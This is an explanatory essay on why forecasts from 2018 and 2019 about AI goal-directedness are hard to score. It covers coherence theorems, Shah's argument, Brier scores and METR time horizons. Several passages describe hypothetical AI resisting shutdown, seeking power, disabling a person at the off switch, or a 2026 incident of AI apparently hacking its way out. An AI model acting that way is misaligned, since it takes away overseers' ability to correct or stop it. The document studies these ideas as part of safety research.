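# Why Retrospective Scoring of Forecasts About AI Agency Stays Contested

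## What was claimed about AI agency in 2018 and 2019, and what it takes to score a forecast

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. In 2018 and 2019, AI safety researchers disagreed about a stronger kind of agency. Some expected any sufficiently capable AI to end up pursuing goals, almost regardless of what its makers wanted. Others thought pursuing goals was a design choice. AI agents are now widely used, and people on both sides say events have proved them right.

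Retrospective scoring means checking what people predicted against what happened. Meteorologists do this routinely. It is harder for the dispute over AI agency, because much of what the researchers wrote was argument about which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and most of their predictions had no dates or probabilities.

### Utility, goals and instrumental goals

Both sides argued in the vocabulary of expected utility, a theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

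EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, and the sum runs over all the outcomes o. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose you value an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Someone offers to take one apple from you and flip a coin, giving you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so you should accept. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices always match the results of this kind of calculation, even if it never does the calculation or represents any such numbers internally.

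Coherence arguments give a reason to expect that a capable machine's choices would fit expected-utility theory. Their common conclusion is that an agent whose choices do not fit the theory will lose things it values for no gain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example. Someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. That person will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more again to swap the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money.

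The best-known theorem in this area, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, puts four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). The other two conditions, continuity and independence, govern how it treats mixtures of gambles. An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, but the theorem does not specify which outcomes have high utility.

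Goal-directedness, a looser idea than those above, is the degree to which a system acts to bring about particular outcomes across varied situations.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. In the online thread known on LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Elliot Olds gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible in the stock market. Olds argued that such an AI would resist being shut down, because it can't make money while it is off, and would try to gain power, because power helps with making money. The same reasoning seems to apply to almost any other final goal. The claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

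### The texts and the two views

Most of the argument took place in a few blog posts and reports:

- December 2018: Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley, published *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.
- January 2019: Shah followed it with a post on whether people would build goal-directed AI anyway.
- January 2019: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a collection of task-focused services.
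- February 2019: Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied to both Yudkowsky and Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).
- 2019: Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, written two years before, appeared on the forum LessWrong.
- June 2019: Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a model that pursues an objective of its own.
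- October 2019: Yann LeCun, Facebook's leading AI scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in public about whether machines would try to preserve themselves. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) is a news report on the exchange from 10 October.

The default view is that sufficiently capable AI will tend to become goal-directed whether or not its makers intend it. People usually assemble this view from several authors' arguments. Yudkowsky argued, in a summary that Ngo quotes, that strong enough optimization should remove any self-defeating pattern of choice that a human could predict. Steve Omohundro's earlier paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which Shah quotes, defined an artificial intelligence as having goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Russell assumed a machine that already has a task and argued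 that it would have a reason to stay switched on. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that training might produce a goal-pursuing model even if no programmer had asked for one.

On the optional view, goal-directedness does not follow from intelligence and depends on how people build and use AI. Drexler marked "world-oriented agency" as necessary for evolved organisms and optional for engineered systems in a table comparing the two. Shah argued that no coherence theorem implies that an intelligent system must have goals. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate.

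The two sides agreed on more than their labels suggest. Drexler granted that others had argued persuasively for mind-like superintelligence as an attractor, a state toward which AI development could drift by design or by accident, but he disputed how many of the possible paths led there. Ngo thought Shah was broadly correct, yet in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he was skeptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. Shah saw good reasons to expect that people would develop goal-directed systems by default, mostly because such systems are useful, so new AI agents don't necessarily count against his view.

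The default view also changed after 2019. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace restated it in terms of incentives. Agents may have reasons to reform their own inconsistent preferences, their makers may select for consistency, and consistent agents may outcompete the rest. AI Impacts added that this pressure could be so weak that it is often irrelevant. This position is easier to defend than a claim of necessity but much harder to score, because a pressure of unknown strength is compatible with nearly any outcome.

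### Four kinds of claim

The 2018 and 2019 writing on AI agency includes logical claims, forecasts about what people would build, forecasts about what training would produce, and recommendations. Only the forecasts can turn out true or false depending on later events.

Shah argued in December 2018 that knowing only that a system is intelligent does not let anyone infer that it has goals. This is a logical claim, so a flaw in his reasoning would refute it, but a market full of goal-directed products would not. He explicitly set aside the separate argument that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. Russell, on the other side of the debate, also made a logical claim, about a toy decision problem in which a machine's only source of reward is fetching coffee. He pointed out that the optimal solution includes disabling a person who might switch the machine off. Product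 launches are not evidence for or against this claim either, because it is about the toy problem.

LeCun replied to Russell that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguards. This amounts to a forecast that engineers will put the safeguards in and that the safeguards will work, and it doesn't dispute Russell's mathematics. In much of the thread, Russell is defending a theorem while LeCun is defending a prediction. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, later complained that the debaters should have been arguing about the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a trained system learns to seek it, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about what its objective may be.

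Drexler also expected AI developers to keep producing systems for particular tasks, with agents as one class of product among many. The products companies sell, and how engineers put those systems together, are evidence for or against this forecast.

Forecasts about training concern what the process produces, regardless of what the builders intended. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers, trained models that themselves search for actions serving an internal objective, to occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Yudkowsky's argument also includes such a forecast, that people would be unable to predict any violation of coherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. But Ngo pointed out that no sequence of choices counts as a violation if utilities can attach to whole histories of the world, so the forecast can fail only under a narrower definition of coherence.

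Advice can be wise or foolish, but ignoring it does not refute it. Russell said that the field needed to change the way it does AI, and Shah suggested looking for designs without the dangerous properties of goal-directed ones. Scoring is harder when a text mixes forecasts with advice. Drexler (2019) called his model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides. If companies go on to build general-purpose agents, a critic could accurately quote him to argue that the description was wrong, and a defender could do the same to argue that the companies took an unwise path against his advice.

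### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A scoreable forecast has an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. The claim that "advanced AI will be agentic" roughly describes an event but gives no date, probability or resolution criterion.

Numerical forecasts were rare in this debate. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, contains one. Shah gave what he called an extremely rough guess of about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against humans, even without further intervention from the people then working on long-term risks. The forecast has a probability and an event but no date, so no particular year without an extinction settles it. It also assumes that those people do nothing more, but they went on working.

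The resolution criterion is the hardest part of a forecast about agency to write, because Shah, Ngo, and Hubinger and colleagues did not share a definition. Shah deliberately left the boundary of "goal-directed" to intuition. Ngo preferred that notion to formal coherence, partly because it is explicitly subjective. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its mechanism: it must internally search through possibilities for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for a way to do so. They also admitted that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, since the term had no general and precise definition and tools for seeing inside neural networks were limited. Two people could therefore watch the same AI system plan and book a trip and disagree about whether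 it counts as an agent, because one judges by its behavior and the other wants evidence about its internals.

Once a forecast has all four parts, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is the mean of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each.

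Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8 can expect an average penalty of 0.16 for announcing 0.8, 0.20 for announcing 1, and 0.25 for announcing 0.5.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a probability of 0.8 should be wrong about one time in five. Judging skill requires a series of forecasts, and the participants in the debate about AI agency did not leave anything close to one.

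### How far an observation should move anyone

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities. Comparing two views requires the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying your odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds you should hold after it.

Someone might start at even odds between the default view and the optional view, then learn that companies are selling AI agents in large numbers. Suppose the default view made this 90% likely, and the optional view made it 80% likely because agents are useful and people like useful products. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so belief in the default view rises from 50% to only about 53%. If the optional view had made the observation just 10% likely, the ratio would be 9 and belief in the default view would rise to 90%. The default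 view made the observation 90% likely in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probability under the optional view.

Small pieces of evidence can add up, but less often than it seems. Six independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would take someone from 50% to about 67%. But when six companies launch similar products in the same year, the launches aren't independent, because each company was watching the others.

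The probabilities in these examples are made up because neither side recorded its own in 2019, so anyone who does the calculation must supply them after the fact. Supporters of the default view will tend to remember the optional view as a confident prediction that agents would stay rare, while supporters of the optional view will tend to remember it as a point about logic. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how forecasters defend failed predictions, which is easy to do when nobody recorded a probability.

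### Words in place of numbers

The claims from 2018 and 2019 did include words that suggest probability, such as "might", "plausible" and "by default". A classic example from the Central Intelligence Agency shows how differently people can interpret such words. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate judged that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

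Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20–80 to 80–20. The invasion never came. Under the Brier score, the most skeptical member's reading would therefore have received a penalty of 0.04 and the most alarmed member's 0.64, sixteen times as much, for the same sentence.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied a few phrases to ranges of odds:

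| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

He had first tried eleven gradations but dropped them because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He left "possible" out of the table. He used the word without a modifier to mean that something was neither certain nor ruled out, and that the analyst could not put odds on it.

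One colleague told Kent that his table used artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision, and Kent conceded that many readers would miss a carefully chosen word anyway. The objection has some force for AI, where a forecast of 0.73 about systems that nobody has built yet would look silly. A range of 60 to 85% avoids that false precision while still ruling something out. The confusion also extended beyond Kent's board. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

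Most of the language about AI agency falls in that second group. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote that an advanced system "could end up" running a powerful optimization procedure its programmers never intended, they used "could" much as Kent used "possible", to warn of something that deserved attention without estimating how likely it was. "By default" is worse because it sounds like a probability. One reader may take it to mean nearly always, and another may take it to mean more often than not unless somebody makes an effort to prevent it. If 60% of advanced systems turned out goal-directed, only the second reader would count the forecast as correct.

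## Rohin Shah's argument that coherence does not entail goal-directed behavior

The claims of 2018 and 2019 are hard to score partly because their wording is vague and partly because people sometimes score claims that were never forecasts. For example, Shah made a purely logical claim in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* in December 2018, but in 2026 a commenter cited a security incident as evidence that his argument had failed.

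Shah was responding to an argument that he used to hear often. He later laid it out in four steps, in the comments on a post from AI Impacts:

1. There will be superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow principles of rationality, so it will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
3. An observer can therefore model it as an expected-utility maximizer.
4. It will therefore pursue instrumental goals and kill everyone.

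Shah objected to the move from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 is true of every possible agent, including harmless ones, so no conclusion about danger can follow from it alone.

### A utility function for every policy

A history is everything an agent has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action after each possible history. Given any policy at all, Shah defines a utility function like this:

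U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, and any departure lowers its total. The policy therefore maximizes U, whatever the policy is.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it runs for ten steps, can either twitch or stay still at each one, and has a utility function that gives one point per twitch. Twitching every time scores 10 and staying still once scores 9, so the robot is an expected-utility maximizer, yet it is hard to see what goal it could have. Shah's other examples are an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent whose policy came from a random generator.

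One reader worried that a twitching robot might still seize resources, because it would want to avoid breaking down and to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximize its twitching would be dangerous. But his robot isn't trying to do anything, and could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, an observer can pick a utility function that assigns a 1 to breaking down at that exact moment.

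The construction needs a small change to cover agents that can stop running. Suppose a policy presses its own off switch at step 3 of 10 and scores 3. A second agent skips the switch, losing one point, and then does what the policy prescribes for the remaining seven steps. It scores 2 + 7 = 9, so the original policy no longer maximizes U. A commenter who had used the same construction in an earlier paper suggested a fix in which an agent earns no more utility after its first departure from the policy. The second agent then scores 2, and the original policy maximizes U again. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming agents that never stop.

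Shah argued that even if every agent maximizes something, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because it is about describing choices compactly. A full description of an agent's choices among ten outcomes would list the preferred outcome in each of 45 pairs. If the preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Gambles can mix the ten outcomes in infinitely many ways, but ten numbers are still enough to describe the preferences of an agent that meets the theorem's conditions. Whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem does not determine that.

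Shah also asked readers to imagine an AI that could predict the universe perfectly. It would face no gambles, so the theorem would reduce to little more than transitivity. He found it absurd to conclude from this that the AI would take over the world.

### Circular preferences and the missing premise

Coherence arguments like Yudkowsky's depend on circular trades, which decision theorists call money pumps. Suppose a trader starts with an apple and a dollar, then pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get an apple back. The trader ends up with an apple and 97 cents.

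Shah's construction applies even to this trader, who seems to be making an obvious mistake. U can assign 1 to each offer the trader accepts and 0 to each one the trader refuses. Accepting all three offers then scores 3, and refusing any of them scores less. By this standard the trader has lost nothing of value, because U gives no weight to the three cents.

Now suppose instead that the trader's utility depends only on the fruit and money in hand. The three trades then require:

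u(cherry, $0.99) > u(apple, $1.00)

u(banana, $0.98) > u(cherry, $0.99)

u(apple, $0.97) > u(banana, $0.98)

Together, these imply u(apple, $0.97) > u(apple, $1.00), so the trader would have to prefer having less money with the same fruit. If we add that more money is better, the preferences contradict each other and the money pump works. The argument therefore needs two premises that are not in the theorem, namely that utility is assigned to the state after the trades and that more money is better. Shah noted that people often add a condition like the second one and get stronger conclusions from it.

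Shah also saw no reason to assume the first premise. A utility function that depends only on the state of the world at one moment leaves out some of what people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. But an agent that cares about how the world will be later has a reason to choose actions for their effects, which makes it goal-directed. Instrumental goals follow from that goal-directedness and some facts about the world.

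Training can supply the missing premise. Suppose a developer trains the fruit trader by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and the score is the money left at the end. The circular trader scores 97 and a trader who refuses every offer scores 100, so training will favor refusing. It would not favor refusing if the developer instead gave a point for each accepted trade. The behavior that training favors therefore depends heavily on what the developer chooses to reward, which no theorem about preferences specifies.

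Readers of the post suggested other premises that could help link coherence to goal-directed behavior. One was that the agent's policy is simple. If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4^150 histories of 150 steps, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a machine that stores an unrelated, random action for each one. This rules out Shah's random policy as a real machine, but not the twitching robot, whose rule fits in a few words. Turner suggested the premise that the reward function is typical. He had proved that for most reward functions, when an agent is sufficiently farsighted, optimal policies tend to steer toward situations that keep more final outcomes available. Rewards that make twitching optimal exist, but they are rare under his assumptions. His proof does not establish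 whether developers choose rewards in a way that resembles those assumptions.

Shah did not deny that premises like these might be true. He "wholeheartedly" agreed that no one would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but pointed out that this is a fact about people. He also expected that an AI maximizing an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

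### What the reviewers accepted

About a year later, LessWrong held a review of its posts from 2018. The two longest assessments of Shah's post both accepted its core argument.

Daniel Filan, who worked at the same research center as Shah, thought the main claim was true and proven but was less sure about the title. He took coherence arguments to include the idea that a sensible agent would not give away limitless money for nothing, which does suggest some goal-directedness. Shah replied that this idea is not a theorem. He might give someone all his money because he thought they shared his values and would spend it better, or because he valued their happiness. He suggested saying "coherence theorems" to make the distinction clearer. Filan, who worried about goal-directedness himself, valued the post because it limited the arguments that people with this worry could validly use.

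Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behavior but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant that they do. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky started from an agent that already has goals and concluded that expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. Kosoy also doubted that people could do without goal-directed AI, because defending the world against dangerous AI would probably require long-term planning on a very large scale.

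Commenters on Kosoy's review discussed Google Maps, which plans routes for people but does not try to acquire power. The reply was that Google Maps works inside a model of the world its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would have to build its own, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would include the fact that resources and power are useful. This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison, though a system could know that power is useful without wanting it.

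Shah also reviewed his own post. Many people had told him that he was missing the point of arguments about expected utility, and he answered that he had done so deliberately. He was claiming only that arguments for AI risk rest on "intuitions and not provable theorems", not that they are wrong. He said it didn't matter much whether Yudkowsky had really made the mistake, because readers of Yudkowsky's essay and viewers of one of his talks came away making it. Kosoy could therefore be right about what Yudkowsky meant without contradicting Shah's claim about what people had learned from him.

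Ronny Fernandez took a similar position to Kosoy's in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He called Shah's argument "technically sound" but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Shah replied that he had already considered and argued against Fernandez's interpretation of goal-directedness in an earlier post.

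### A force toward goals, and a change of title

In a 2021 post for AI Impacts, Grace tried to restore the link between coherence and goal-directed behavior by treating coherence as a pressure on agents. She argued that Shah's construction shows only that an observer can describe any behavior as coherent. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. The fruit trader may look coherent under a made-up utility function, but a trader who wants to keep the three cents has a reason to change.

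Shah replied that she had mistaken his target. He thought the argument worked if you assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He was attacking the idea that a superintelligent agent must care about things at all, which he found much less obvious than it sounds. For example, he thought it "at best questionable" to call GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a system that cares about things.

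Grace then distinguished two senses of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Her version of the argument was that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximizer, and that superintelligent machines will therefore strongly have goals. Shah said this made sense, and that the doubtful step was the one from being intelligent to weakly having goals. Grace thought the pressure to become a maximizer was probably absent in systems with no goals at all. She thought it might be substantial across most of the range between having no goals and strongly having them, or only near the strong end.

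Ngo had a more basic objection. Grace's answer to Shah depended on an agent's real preferences, as opposed to ones that an observer reads into its behavior. But she fell back on behavior when she defined a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes over others. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, such as that more points are always better. People can also die from too much damage, but that does not mean they have health points.

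Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought a health-points theory would be a big step forward if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could be useful for that, but he would not want anyone to use it to design an artificial liver, because it has nothing to do with cells or metabolic pathways. His objection is serious for anyone hoping to score Grace's version. Without a way to identify a system's preferences apart from its behavior, it is difficult to tell whether the pressure she described has acted on it.

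Shah's post also changed its title, which was originally *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. During the 2021 discussion, Shah asked how to make his meaning clearer, and Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" with "entail". Bensinger explained that "imply" tends to be probabilistic in everyday English, but Shah meant it in the mathematical and logical sense. By December 2024 the post was called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, although its web address still contained "imply". Bensinger's suggestion is the most likely reason for the change. Readers who took "imply" in the everyday sense would have thought Shah meant that coherence gives no reason to expect goals, which is much closer to a forecast than the logical claim he intended.

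### Whether coherence theorems exist

Shah and Grace both accepted that coherence theorems exist and argued about what follows from them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley denied that they exist. He argued that none of the theorems cited under that name shows what the coherence argument requires, which is that an agent risks choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that an agent will lose anything by violating one of the theorem's four conditions.

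The completeness condition is the most vulnerable. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and may still be unable to rank them after the Paris employer cuts its offer by $100. That person could swap the original Paris job for the Rome job, then the Rome job for the worse Paris one, and end up $100 poorer. But someone with incomplete preferences can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up.

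In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title "straightforwardly wrong" and asked for a more compelling case against completeness and a response to other versions of the betting arguments. The title is broader than the example about jobs could justify. But Thornley's challenge applies to Grace's version of the argument as well as the one Shah attacked. If agents can avoid losses while keeping incomplete preferences, avoiding losses does not always give them a reason to become expected-utility maximizers.

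### The 2026 exchange

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments under Shah's original post. A commenter restated the money pump with apples, bananas and cherries, and said that Shah had failed to track what the original argument was about. The commenter said the theory had always included a practical claim that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, as evolution does in animals. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. The commenter said this was why the Hugging Face incident had happened "in practice", and argued that AIs with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to hack their way out. The incident was a July 2026 attack on a company that hosts AI models, and Platformer's *A big week for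 AI denialism* (2026) covered its aftermath.

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason that still has to be supplied. The second is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will pursue dangerous instrumental goals. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough without the first. This commenter accepted training on outcomes as a perfectly good reason, and noted that developers already do it, especially when they reward models for answers that a program can check. This commenter also accused the first commenter of leaving the first part unstated in past writings.

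Someone else thought that Shah's title was false and had misled many people, but that the post was otherwise fine. They added that developers now train AI systems, approximately, to maximize reward, and that Shah had never denied that such systems could be goal-directed. The commenter who had set out the two parts defended the title, arguing that an agent with strange preferences can be perfectly coherent if "coherent" means satisfying your own preferences well. If it means bringing about future outcomes effectively, coherence does lead to goal-directedness, but partly because that definition already includes it.

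If Yudkowsky's argument always included a premise about training, Shah's post doesn't answer it, and the first commenter's complaint was fair. But the commenter's defense relies on that premise, so it supports Shah's claim that the theorem needs an additional premise to imply goal-directed behavior.

### What an incident can show about entailment

The claim that intelligence entails having goals means that an intelligent system without goals is impossible. A single possible counterexample refutes this, even if nobody ever builds it. Shah's counterexample is a robot that contains an accurate model of the world but never uses it to decide how to move. The counterexample still holds even if later systems have goals.

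To answer Shah, a critic has to find a flaw in the counterexample. The critic could say that a robot that never uses its knowledge is not intelligent. Shah anticipated this and replied that it makes goals part of the definition of intelligence. The useful question is then whether people should build intelligent systems at all, if other kinds of system could do the same jobs with less risk.

The Hugging Face incident could still be evidence about the premise that links coherence to goal-directed behavior. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that training on outcomes usually produces AI systems that pursue outcomes outside their assigned tasks, and judged the incident three times as probable if that were true as if it were false. They should then raise their probability to 75%. That would change their view of AI substantially and count against any prediction that such training was harmless.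 Shah's logical claim implies no probability for the incident, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the claim.

In 2021 Shah wrote that a person whose whole case was "VNM theorem, therefore 99%" should become less confident, although he doubted that many people had reasoned that way. Someone who had might have dropped to 70% after reading his post and gone back to 99% after the incident. The second 99% would rest on evidence about how trained AI systems behave, which nobody could have got from the theorem. It therefore wouldn't show that Shah had misled them, though they might naturally conclude that he had.

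## Rohin Shah's January 2019 reasons for and against expecting goal-directed AI

In January 2019, Shah considered whether people might build AI that has goals even if intelligence doesn't entail having them. His posts that month, his replies to readers and an interview in August contain several statements that look like forecasts.

A strict scorer keeps Shah's hedges and conditions and asks whether events have shown each statement to be true or false. A lenient scorer asks whether AI has developed roughly as he described.

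Shah distinguished "agent" from "goal-directed", so counting the AI agents now on sale won't settle much on either reading. He thought an AI that learns to imitate a person could be an agent without being goal-directed. One reader doubted this because predicting what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation seemed to require the same kind of reasoning, which would make the imitator goal-directed too. Shah answered with the example of an assistant whose user drops goal X for goal Y. If the assistant switches too, he argued, it was never really directed at X, only at whatever the user wanted. He conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he had in mind, which was closer to pursuing the standard instrumental goals.

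### Economic pressure

Shah thought it "quite likely", though not "set in stone", that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. People have goals, want help with them, and find it easy to phrase what they want as a goal. Goal-directed search can also find solutions that no person would have thought of, such as the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo. Humans are goal-directed and are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, but Shah gave this less weight because it is a sample of one.

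Shah also pointed out that the economic argument implies only that a person and an AI working together should be goal-directed, and the person could supply the goal. He expected this to matter less once the AI was much more intelligent than its user, because the user would then probably do best to delegate most decisions to it.

People still supply much of the direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. People have also begun to delegate their shopping. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that commerce through AI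 agents had grown 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base.

Shah was right on the lenient reading, because companies sell systems that pursue goals assigned by an instruction or a task. On the strict reading, the forecast is still open, because it was about superintelligent systems and assigned goals may not be the kind he meant.

### A day's work, and what a time horizon measures

Shah described an alternative to full delegation in which a person decides each day what an agent should do, and the agent plans "over the course of a day, but no longer". He introduced the idea with "you could imagine" and "perhaps", so he was describing a possible design and did not predict that anyone would adopt it. He also thought that very powerful optimization over a single day was probably unsafe.

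It is tempting to test this against METR's time horizons, which sound like the length of time an AI can work alone. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explicitly rejects that interpretation. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most tasks, METR pays specialists to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

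P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t. The 50% time horizon is h, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The news site The Decoder gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If h is exactly 16 hours, then b is 1, and the model should complete about 89% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

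The curve describes an average, and individual tasks vary a lot. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This calculation doesn't measure how far into the future a model considers consequences when it chooses an action. It doesn't measure how long the AI runs either, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running time wouldn't demonstrate foresight, because a thermostat can run for ten years while reacting only to the current temperature, and a chess program can calculate many moves ahead in a second. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that planned the whole job in advance would get the same score as one that fixed each problem as it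 appeared, provided the program worked at the end.

The horizons have grown quickly. The table combines METR estimates that Lee (2026) lists in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* with The Decoder's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
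| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This growth rate is more certain than the horizon estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

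Equal multiples on this scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Everyday work also seems harder than the benchmark. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, AI completes real tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward.

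METR's latest update came out on November 20, 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

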